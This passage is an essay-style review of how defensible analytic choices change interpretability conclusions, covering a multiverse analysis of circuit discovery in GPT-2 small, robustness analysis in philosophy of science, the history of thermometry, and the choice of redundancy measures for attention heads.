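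But when analyses take little effort to run, it is also easier to obtain a desired result. Bertran and colleagues found that the choice of language model, and the persona it was told to adopt, shifted the agents' results even among methodologically sound analyses. An AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports to be sound, so someone could generate many analyses, keep only the favourable ones, and still present work that passes review. A hundred analyses by one model are also not equivalent to a hundred independent opinions, since they may share that model's tendencies.

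*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about selective reporting and adds that large sets of poorly justified analyses can hide real effects. The study also tested how 48 people responded to analyses by an AI agent. Participants who saw only one analysis, with an extreme result, relied on it too heavily. Those who also saw alternatives relied on it less and ended closer to the median of all the analyses. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested specific alternatives. Showing nine results instead of three added little benefit, which suggests that a short, well-chosen set may serve readers nearly as well as a long one. The study used the median only as a convenient benchmark, though, and when the alternatives are rival definitions, there is no reason to want readers to end up near it.

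Most of these systems deal with choices about data and statistics. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to lay out conceptual decisions, such as how to interpret a question or what to assume. The system checks that the options for each decision are distinct and that none is missing, and repairs the list if it fails. The researchers worked with experts to adapt it to philosophy, poetry and the annotation of AI behaviour, and tested it with 15 people. Nobody in the study used it to choose a scientific measure, but a similar system might alert a researcher to the rival definitions of "redundancy" before the analysis begins. It could also easily propose a new definition, but the researcher would need a reason to include it.

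## A multiverse analysis of circuit discovery

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of one circuit-discovery problem and measured how often the written conclusion changed. The EU's AI Act motivated the study. It requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that describes how the system reaches its decisions, but it gives little technical guidance on how to explain a model. Circuits are an obvious source of evidence for this documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they examined the same system with the same tool but chose different defensible settings.

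### From settings to a written claim

The model is GPT-2 small, and the task is *indirect object identification*, the John and Mary task that Miller and colleagues used to compare faithfulness scores. The model made only 225 errors when *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 26,000 such prompts.

Mahale's grid has 15,840 specifications, which combine seven kinds of choice, including the objective that the discovery algorithm optimises, the kind of ablation, the metric that scores a circuit and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, so it is hard to dismiss any of them as eccentric. A threshold rule set the circuit size for each specification, so size was not one of the seven choices. The resulting circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections.

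Before the main run, Mahale committed the plan, including the grid and the threshold rule, to a public repository with a timestamp, which rules out adding or removing grid entries afterwards.

A fixed program, which Mahale calls the *claim map*, then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind Annex IV of the Act requires. The statement depends on the band of layers the circuit occupies and whether it is small or large. Mahale requires the claim map to be published code that always gives the same output for the same circuit, and rules out using a language model because it might describe one circuit in two ways. The analysis would then count a change of wording as a change in the evidence.

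### The flip rate

The *flip rate* is the probability that two specifications drawn at random yield different claims. If $N$ specifications yield a claim and $n_c$ of them yield claim $c$, it is

$$F=1-\sum_c\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose six of ten specifications lead to one claim, three to a second and one to a third. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one specification and then another. Both lead to the first claim in 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws, to the second in 3 × 2 = 6, and to the third in none. The two specifications therefore agree in 36 of the 90 draws, and the flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6.

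Mahale also proposes a criterion for whether a claim is fit to file. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of specifications that yield the most common claim. That claim is *filable* at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^*\ge 1-\alpha$. In the example $\pi^*$ is 0.6, so the most common claim is filable only if the regulator tolerates 40% of defensible analyses yielding a different claim. The regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. The company filing the claim has to list the defensible options, cite a source for each, and report how many of the resulting analyses agree.

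The two numbers measure different things. If the same ten specifications had split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, $\pi^*$ would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would be 0.67 because the four minority results would also differ from one another.

### What the grid produced

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 yielded a claim. The flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). Among the specifications that yielded a claim, the most common claim was that the behaviour is in the early layers (41.1%), followed by the late layers (28.5%). The other 30.4% must have been spread over at least five further claims to produce such a high flip rate. The early-layers claim could be filed only at a tolerance of 58.9%, which no regulator is likely to accept.

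| Specifications compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Any two | 73.2% |
| Two with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Two with the same circuit size, ignoring size in the claim | 27.1% |

The evaluation metric affected the claim more than any of the other six choices did, but standardizing it would still leave most of the disagreement. Holding circuit size constant reduced the disagreement far more, though the 27.1% that remained exceeded the limit Mahale had registered.

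The choice that most affected the claim differed from the one that most affected which connections a circuit contained. Two circuits with no connections in common can yield the same claim because both lie in the late layers, while two that share most of their connections can yield different claims because they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between bands. Standardising the choice that most affects circuit structure would therefore make the circuits overlap more, but would not necessarily make the claims more consistent.

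### Discarded specifications

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) yielded no claim. One of the seven documented discovery objectives did not run on the software library's own standard task. Mahale had decided in advance not to repair failures, which avoids one kind of bias. But the failures were uneven, and about half of the surviving results came from one metric.

The flip rate depends on which specifications survive. Suppose one metric always leads to "early layers" and another always leads to "late layers", with 100 specifications each. If all of them survive, two random specifications disagree about half the time. If 90 survive with the first metric and only 10 with the second, the flip rate drops to 18%, although neither metric has become more reliable. The 73.2% therefore describes the mix of specifications that survived, and it could have been higher or lower if different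 ones had failed.

### Circuit size

Circuit size distorts the pooled results more seriously. The claim includes a size class, so a circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 yield different claims even if both lie in the same layers. About four-fifths of all pairs compare circuits of different sizes. Size differences also limit the Jaccard index between circuits, so the median of 0.04 that Mahale reports doesn't by itself show almost complete structural disagreement. A circuit of 10 connections can't have an index above 0.001 with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

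Mahale also applied the claim map to random circuits of the same sizes to see how much of the disagreement was specific to circuit discovery.

| Connections | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
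| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

With 5,000 connections or more, every discovered circuit of a given size yielded the same claim. Random circuits of those sizes also yielded only one claim, so this agreement is not evidence that analysts are converging on an explanation. A circuit that large probably spreads over the layers in much the same way whichever connections it contains, so the claim map gives it the same label. The 27.1% therefore averages two very different rates. Circuits of the same size disagreed about 45% of the time up to 2,000 connections (weighting each row by its number of pairs) and never at larger sizes.

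Accounting for size also reversed the comparison with random circuits. In the pooled data, random circuits yielded more consistent claims than discovered ones. The table shows that this comes from circuits of 500 to 2,000 connections, where random circuits already yield almost uniform claims. Discovered circuits yielded more consistent claims at every size of 200 connections or fewer. Weighted by pairs again, the flip rate within a size is about 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Discovery therefore makes the claim more stable than chance would, but still far from stable enough to report.

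Mahale reports these breakdowns beside the registered pooled figures and recommends the same for any multiverse analysis whose specifications select objects of different sizes.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

A model may have several routes that do the same job. An algorithm that removes connections one at a time then has to keep one of those routes, and a small change in the data or settings can affect which one it keeps. In that case, two circuits with little overlap would each describe part of the same mechanism, and a high flip rate would be evidence about the descriptions more than about the model.

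Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found strong evidence of this in another setting. They gave models random words followed by a partial repeat, such as "A B C D … A B C", where the right continuation is D. They kept the task the same but drew the words from four bands, from rare to very common in the models' training data, and added a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

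Circuits from different bands looked specialised, with an average Jaccard index between them of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. But when the researchers repeated the extraction for the same band with fresh prompts, the circuits overlapped only slightly more, by 0.013 to 0.032, so most of the variation also appeared within bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections that appeared in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits. In a test that didn't use the circuits, the researchers moved a model's internal activity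 from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the same four models, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those models, the circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The main result also held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where connections specific to one band transferred at 94% to 99%.

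Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and varied the data, whereas Mahale did the reverse. This is the main limitation for judging Mahale's result. Their study shows that low overlap is compatible with a single mechanism, but not that Mahale's circuits share one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* interprets similar evidence differently. Its method searches for circuits that overlap as little as possible and finds several for the same task that are all faithful, sparse and complete. The paper treats these as competing mechanisms.

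### The reply from functional agreement

Mahale's answer to the objection is that interchangeable circuits should be right and wrong on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts in this respect. Some of that agreement is chance, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of prompts by chance. If they actually agreed on 84%, kappa would be 0.5. Mahale's pairs had a kappa of 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

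This reply is weaker than it looks. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and guessing between two names gives about 50%. A third of the surviving claims came from circuits of 10 connections, at the bottom of that range. Two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero, but this is not evidence about how GPT-2 does the task, because neither circuit does it. Bayat Makou and colleagues had a related problem with circuits that they built by ranking connections on a gradient-based score. When limited to the size of their main circuits, these kept only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models. There seems to be little reason for a filing to include circuits that fail at the task, and excluding them might change the flip rate considerably.

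Among the accurate circuits, kappa depends on a few errors. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and their five errors fall on different prompts. They agree on 90 prompts, but kappa is slightly below zero. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits for this task generally reproduce the model's errors poorly. With mean-ablation, the hand-made circuit of 26 heads matched 99.5% of GPT-2 small's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Given the model's error rate of about 0.9%, these figures imply that the circuit and the model agree on nearly 99% of prompts, but kappa is only about 0.17. By Mahale's reasoning, the circuit would hardly be related to the model it came from.

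Zhang and colleagues traced some of the missing errors to attention heads that the circuit leaves out. Restoring selected heads at particular tokens raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Low agreement on errors can therefore mean that circuits share the same main mechanism but omit different minor influences. It is still a defect in an explanation, especially one that a regulator might consult after a failure.

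Kappa was also low in the study that Mahale was answering. Bayat Makou and colleagues report values near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands, although their transfer tests indicated a single mechanism. A better reply would be to run those transfer tests on the accurate circuits in Mahale's grid, since it is still unknown whether those circuits share a mechanism.

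Mahale also predicted that claims would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. In the pooled data they did, by 33.4 percentage points (73.2% against 39.7%), above the registered minimum of 10. But size produced most of this result as well, since the gap within a single size was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six.

The objection matters less for the filing. Even if the circuits reflect one mechanism, "early layers" and "late layers" are both incomplete descriptions of it, and someone who reads only one of them will be misled about where the behaviour happens.

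### One model and one claim map

Mahale's results cover one model, one task and one software library. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m, with a grid of 924 runs and criteria for success and failure, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Mahale doesn't predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall in larger models, which have more layers and connections.

The library lacks at least one defensible method, *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's activity with a learned constant. Mahale argues that the measured flip rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate for the field's full set of choices. That doesn't follow, because new specifications can agree with the majority. If we added ten specifications to the earlier example and all gave the most common claim, the split would become 16, 3 and 1, and the flip rate would fall from 0.6 to 0.35.

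The claim map is the most debatable part of the design. Dividing the layers into different bands would change the flip rate even with the same circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues more generally that a circuit claim is incomplete unless it specifies which subgraph the researcher reports, the pruning threshold and the level at which circuits are compared. Vague claims also meet the filability criterion more easily. "The model uses attention heads to do this task" would probably pass at any tolerance, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it. A filing would need a minimum level of detail as well as a high $\pi^*$, and Mahale's criterion doesn't set that minimum.

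One could instead report only what the circuits have in common. *CIRCUS* applies several threshold settings to the same graph and keeps only the connections that pass all of them. The result is 28 times smaller than the union of all the versions but retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence. Such strict consensus works when the versions are fairly similar. In Mahale's grid, a circuit limited to connections found under every specification could have at most 10. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, whereas those found in at least three conditions kept nearly all of it. A majority rule may therefore be more useful than strict consensus, but its result, like the flip rate, depends on which specifications are in the grid.

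## When agreement between measures counts as evidence

Researchers who keep only the connections found under most specifications assume that agreement is evidence of truth. Philosophers of science call the search for results that hold across different methods *robustness analysis*, and they disagree about when it works.

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) gives the best-known argument for treating agreement as evidence. Ecologists have to simplify so much that all their models are false in some respect. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

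He used three quite different models to reach one such result, that species evolve to use a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. He contrasted this with a fragile result. In a standard equation for population growth, a higher rate of increase leads to a smaller average population, but adding deaths from an outside predator can reverse this effect.

William Wimsatt later expressed the idea as a simple calculation, which Schupbach sets out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). If each of $n$ methods is wrong with probability $p$, the probability that all of them are wrong is $p^n$, but only if their errors are independent. Three independent methods that are each wrong one time in five would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time.

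### What a shared term does to the odds

Suppose a researcher uses five measures to test the claim that two attention heads act jointly. Each measure supports the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so one supporting result multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the measures are independent, five supporting results multiply the odds by $1.8^5$, or about 19. But if all five formulas contain the same term, and that term alone determines the result, the first result guarantees the other four, and all five together multiply the odds by only 1.8.

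The researcher usually doesn't know whether the measures share a term. If there is a 10% chance that they do, the probability that all five support a true claim is 0.9 × 0.9⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.621. For a false claim it is 0.9 × 0.5⁵ + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.078, so unanimous support is about 8 times as likely when the claim is true.

| Chance that one shared term decides all five verdicts | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
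|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 100% | 1.8 | 64% |

Even a small suspicion that the measures share a term greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. A false claim would seldom pass five independent tests, so if one passes all five, a shared term is a more likely explanation than chance.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that the factors by which each result changes the odds of a claim can be multiplied if the results are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Using different equipment or theories does not guarantee this independence. In their example, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for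 each feature, so each clue alone raises the odds that the murderer is from La Jolla by a factor of 1.5. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others. A detective who multiplied the two factors would raise the odds by a factor of 2.25, when the clues together halve them. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived.

Shared assumptions are a more common problem. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure in bacteria that they called the mesosome, using both light and electron microscopes and several ways of preserving the cells. It turned out to be an artefact of a preparation technique that the methods shared. But a shared weak point doesn't make a conclusion false. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that passes traits between bacteria. They were right, although critics fairly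 objected that all six tests used samples purified in the same way, which might still have contained some protein.

Studies of attention heads have a similar weakness if they record only the size of each head's output. If size misses the information that the heads carry, every known redundancy function will give wrong results when applied to those recordings. Comparing the functions won't reveal the error, because it tests only the choice of function.

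### Objections and replies

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected Levins's argument. As Weisberg (2005) reconstructs their objection in *Robustness Analysis*, a researcher may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or know neither. A result that follows from all the models must be true only if at least one of them is true. Yet ecologists use robustness analysis because all their models are idealised, and so false. Orzack and Sober also pointed out that models built around a common assumption can't be independent, since a result that follows from one is more likely to follow from the others.

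Weisberg replies that robustness analysis establishes a conditional statement. His example is a model of predators and prey in which the average number of predators is $r/a$ and the average number of prey is $m/(ab)$, where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ the death rate of the predators, $a$ the rate of capture and $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey. Limiting how many prey the environment can support changes much of the model's behaviour, but the pesticide still favours the prey, even after a further limit on how much each predator can eat. The models therefore support the statement that if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, then, other things being equal, a general pesticide favours the prey. Observation is needed to establish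 whether a particular lake or forest meets the condition. Confidence that such equations can describe populations at all comes from their earlier successes, not from the agreement between the models.

This reply applies well to definitions of redundancy. If the parts of a decomposition obey the three equations, a system with negative co-information has more synergy than redundancy. Measures that obey the equations must therefore agree on this, so their agreement is no further evidence for it. Their agreement also can't show that information obeys the equations, and Kolchinsky denies that it does.

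Schupbach replies that independence was the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jittering in water. He found the same motion with other kinds of pollen, which ruled out the shape of the first kind as the cause. He then found it with powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were alike in almost every respect, so an error in one would probably have affected the others. They were still informative, because each could have come out differently if some rival explanation had been correct. On Schupbach's account, a new test helps if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts agreement and a rival that hasn't been ruled out strongly predicts disagreement.

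The gain from eliminating a rival explanation depends on how probable the rival was. Suppose a physicist gives the molecular explanation of the motion a probability of 50%, a vital force 40% and all other explanations 10%. If the mineral experiment eliminates the vital force and the remaining explanations all predict its result, the molecular explanation rises to 50/60, or 83%. If the vital force had started at 5% and all other explanations at 45%, it would rise only to 53%.

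One rival explanation for the synergistic core in language models is that the middle-layer heads are steady and MMI counts steadiness as synergy. Repeating the analysis with $I_{\min}$ would not test this explanation, because $I_{\min}$ also counts steadiness as synergy. Finding the same layer pattern with BROJA or $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, which don't count it that way, would be evidence against the explanation, even though the new analysis would share its prompts, recordings and most of its assumptions with the old one.

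Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but argues that it fails for many comparisons between models. The hypothesis meant to explain the agreement must include the claim that the models are adequate for the question, and not by luck. If the models make incompatible assumptions, a researcher may think that at most one of them can be adequate, which rules out this explanation. Alternatively, the researcher may think the differences are irrelevant to the result, in which case no rival explanation predicts that the models will disagree.

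Harris illustrates the two positions with witnesses to a murder. At most one person in Room A saw it, and the others can only guess or lie. In Room B either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to the same answer, so questioning a second person adds no evidence. Agreement in Room A does add evidence, although Schupbach's account can't explain why. Suppose Room A holds ten people, exactly one of whom is a truthful witness, and the other nine guess independently among four suspects. If the first person questioned names a suspect, the odds that the suspect is guilty rise by a factor of 1.4. If the first five all name the same suspect, the factor is 5. If all ten do, that suspect must be guilty, because the witness is among them.

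Agreement between measures that coincide by construction, as MMI and BROJA do for Gaussian variables with a single target, adds no evidence. Agreement between MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ could count as evidence, but only for someone who believes that one of the definitions being compared is correct. If one is, a result that holds under all of them must hold under the correct one. Orzack and Sober regard this as the only case in which it is safe to infer from agreement that a result is true. Someone who thinks that no definition is uniquely correct can still say that the result doesn't depend on the choice among the definitions tried, but can't treat their agreement as several confirmations of one fact.

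That also limits the calculation with five measures, which assumes that the claim is true or false regardless of the measures' results. "These two heads act jointly" may be such a claim, because removing the heads could show it to be wrong. But "This pair has more synergy than that one" is neither true nor false until someone defines synergy.

Levins met this problem too, in measuring *niche breadth*, the range of conditions in which a species lives. If $p_i$ is the proportion of a species found in habitat $i$, two formulas meet all his requirements:

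$$B_1=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad B_2=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Both measures give $N$ for a species spread evenly over $N$ habitats. For a species with 90% of its members in one habitat and 10% in another, they give 1.38 and 1.22. In Levins's data on Puerto Rican fruit flies, *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than a species labelled X6 by the first measure (14.4 against 13.9) and a narrower one by the second (10.5 against 12.0). Levins said neither measure is "true" in the way a proposed structure for haemoglobin can be. He advised ecologists to present both, and thought the eventual choice would depend partly on which one led to biological predictions.

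### What a split verdict supports

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that robustness analysis gives no guidance when guidance is most needed. Different kinds of evidence usually conflict, and he calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases because having several kinds of evidence created the problem. His example is how influenza spreads. Clinical experience suggested that it spread through close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggested that it could spread through the air. Health authorities still had to decide which masks to buy. The British guideline appealed to the "balance of evidence" but did not specify how the evidence had been weighed.

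*Robust and Discordant Evidence* answers that robustness is also an aim of inquiry, and that a conflict is therefore a reason to investigate its cause. This is good advice when the conflict comes from error, but when it comes from rival definitions, the investigation may find that nobody made one.

Counting the measures for and against a claim is misleading even when the measures are independent and estimate the same quantity. With the earlier probabilities, a supporting result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and an opposing result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Four supporting results and one opposing result therefore multiply the odds by 2.1. Three supporting and two opposing results multiply them by 0.23, so the evidence opposes the claim although most of the measures support it. This happens because a true claim that passes on each measure with probability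 0.9 would rarely fail on two out of five.

Stegenga separates two kinds of conflict. Evidence is *inconsistent* if one method supports a claim and another supports its denial. It is *incongruent* if the methods produce results about different things, which bear on the same claim only with further assumptions. Two noisy estimates of MMI synergy can be inconsistent. A disagreement between MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ is better understood as incongruence, although the shared label "synergy" makes it look like inconsistency.

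When measures disagree about a result, the researcher can sometimes still make a *narrower claim* that the measures all support. MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$ disagreed about which of two Gaussian pairs had more synergy, but they agreed that pair A was net synergistic and pair B net redundant. The narrower claim has to answer a question that someone would have asked anyway, because researchers can always find something on which all measures agree if they weaken the statement far enough.

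In other cases, disagreement between measures supports two claims, if researchers can use each measure to answer a different question. For example, one network can contain all the information in another but arrange it differently, and a researcher can report both facts without deciding which one "similarity" refers to. Reporting both results is less satisfactory for MMI and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, because few readers have separate uses for the two kinds of synergy.

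There may also be no claim to make. If the definitions rank two layers in opposite orders, the evidence doesn't support an unqualified claim that one is more synergistic than the other. The same is true when several tests are meant to estimate one quantity and conflict for unknown reasons. In that case, making a separate claim for each test would only present measurement error as a set of new concepts.

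### Thermometers without a standard

Physicists once had to choose between measures of temperature with no agreed standard to check them against. Early thermometers contained mercury, alcohol or air. Makers could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on each and divide the interval evenly, but these substances expand differently, so the thermometers disagreed between those two points. Physicists could not test which substance expands evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

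One proposed test for choosing between thermometers was to mix equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C and see which thermometer read 50°C. The test assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and checking that assumption requires a trustworthy thermometer.

Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), which draws on the work of the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, describes a different approach that the French physicist Victor Regnault took in the 1840s. Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another when he changed details of their construction, rather than asking which thermometer was correct. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.

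The test needs hardly any theory beyond the principle that a body has only one temperature at a time, so a type of instrument that gives several values for the same situation can't define temperature by itself. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because air thermometers might all have been wrong in the same way. Mapping Ignorance notes that Chang is careful not to claim that Regnault escaped circularity for good.

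Physicists made further progress by improving the theory and the instruments together, a process Chang calls *epistemic iteration*. Thermometers that were good enough to reveal regularities in heat and gases helped physicists to develop thermodynamics. William Thomson then used that theory to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. An ideal reversible engine takes in heat $Q_1$ from a hot body and gives out heat $Q_2$ to a cold one, and the ratio of their temperatures is defined by

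$$\frac{T_1}{T_2}=\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

Nobody can build such an engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with Thomson's scale. They still needed ordinary thermometers for these experiments, but this circularity did little harm because the corrections were so small that a slight error in measuring them hardly affected the corrected temperature.

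### A comparability test for redundancy functions

A similar test for redundancy functions would change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the result stays the same. An obvious change is to rename a variable's values, but all five measures compared earlier pass that test, so it can't help to choose among them.

Another possible test is to analyse two unrelated systems separately and then as one. The two-bit copy, for example, consists of two independent coins and a record of each. A single coin and its record have no redundancy, because only one source is involved. The combined system also has none under BROJA and $I_{\mathrm{dep}}$, but it has some under the other three measures. One could also calculate redundancy about a whole target and then component by component. Only shared exclusions, which obeys the target chain rule, passes that test.

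None of the five measures therefore passes all three tests. Regnault's test left him with a usable instrument, but a researcher who applied these three would have no measure left, or would have to argue about which test to drop. Researchers disagree about whether dividing a target into components should leave redundancy unchanged, whereas nobody in Regnault's time thought that a thermometer's glass should affect the temperature of what it measured.

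The rival thermometers also had more in common to begin with than redundancy functions do. Mercury and air both expand as they get hotter, so both kinds of thermometer ranked any two bodies in the same order, even when they disagreed about the number of degrees between them. Nonnegative redundancy functions must agree on Williams and Beer's three simple cases, such as the exclusive-or, which are something like fixed points. Outside these cases, two functions can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, as they did for the Gaussian pairs.

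The largest difference is that redundancy lacks a successful theory, like thermodynamics, that uses the quantity and could help researchers correct how they measure it. Ablation experiments might be a start toward one. Researchers could test which definition best predicts the damage from removing two components together, given the damage from removing each alone, and then revise that definition where its predictions fail. Success across many models would be a reason to prefer the definition for explaining how networks respond to damage, but someone studying how much of a secret two parties share could still use a different one.

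## Choosing a main measure and reporting the rest

Researchers don't yet have a theory for correcting their measures of redundancy, so anyone who publishes a finding about redundancy has to argue for a definition and show what depends on that choice. The researcher should word the claim first, choose the main measure before seeing any results, and then report enough for readers who prefer another definition to assess the claim. Reviewers can check the same steps.

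### Wording the claim

"These heads are synergistic" could mean that the heads matter to the model's output, which ablation can test. It could also mean that two heads together carry more information about a target than the sum of what each carries alone, which the sign of the co-information settles. Or it could mean that a certain number of bits is available only from the pair, and only this meaning needs a redundancy function.

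The recordings behind the synergistic core could have answered the second question. Take the current sizes of two heads' outputs as the sources, and both of their next sizes together as one target. The co-information is then

$$C=I(X;X',Y')+I(Y;X',Y')-I(X,Y;X',Y').$$

For two unconnected heads that each correlate at 0.8 with their own past, this is 0.737 + 0.737 − 1.474 = 0 bits, while MMI gives the same pair 1.474 bits of persistent synergy. Unconnected heads would therefore not look net synergistic just because each correlates with its own past. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported differences in rank instead.

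Sometimes a researcher can restrict the data so that the definition hardly matters. Riedl and Rosas do this with an experiment in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI. On questions that the AI could not solve alone, they argue, the AI by itself carries almost no information about the outcome. Under nonnegative measures, redundancy can't exceed what the weaker source carries, so it is close to zero too. People still did better on these questions with the AI than alone. Riedl and Rosas attribute the gain to synergy and say that this estimate does not depend on the choice of redundancy measure. That holds for nonnegative measures but not for shared exclusions, which allows redundancy between sources that carry nothing individually. Their step from better answers to bits is also loose, because they translate a statistical model of ability into the terms of a decomposition.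 But the idea still applies to attention heads. If one head of a pair carries less than 0.01 bits about the target, the pair's synergy differs by less than 0.01 bits between any two nonnegative definitions.

Supporting a causal claim takes more than choosing the right measure. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers must disclose their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which their evidence would establish the claim. For two heads that seem to act jointly, one such assumption is that no third component drives both.

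### Grounds for choosing a measure

If the claim does need a contested quantity, the researcher should commit to a main measure in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers fix the model version, settings and exact prompts, disclose their pilot tests, and mark which analyses are confirmatory. An interpretability study could also register the redundancy function, the estimator and the boundaries between early, middle and late layers. Disclosing pilot tests is important here because someone who has already seen MMI produce a clean peak in one Gemma model knows that result when registering MMI for the next.

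The best reason to choose a measure is that it fits the claim. Liardi and colleagues suggest asking what independent sources ought to contribute. They write that when the sources are two parts of a system and the target is the next state of both, one could expect independent parts to carry only unique information. This expectation rules out MMI, which the synergistic-core study almost certainly used with this kind of target. Pedro Mediano is an author of both papers, so the conflict is not between rival schools.

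Liardi and colleagues also describe two pictures of how sources relate to a target. In the "camel" picture, the sources jointly construct the target, as the inputs of an AND gate determine its output. Attention heads that feed a later head fit this picture. In the "elephant" picture, the sources are partial and possibly overlapping observations of the target. Neurons that a researcher reads to identify the digit in an image fit this one, since each carries some evidence about the digit. A measure that suits one picture can have apparent faults that arise only when it is judged by the other. The data also limit the choice of measure, because some definitions exist only for discrete variables, and some of those require every combination of values to have a nonzero probability.

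A measure's practical interpretation is a good reason to choose it only if that interpretation applies to the system being studied. BROJA's interpretation involves two people who each see one source and have to make decisions. A researcher who trains a classifier on one head's output is in that position, but the later layers of a transformer are not, because they read a running total that includes the outputs of all earlier heads. BROJA is therefore easier to defend for a claim about what someone could learn from a head's output than for a claim about how the model uses that output.

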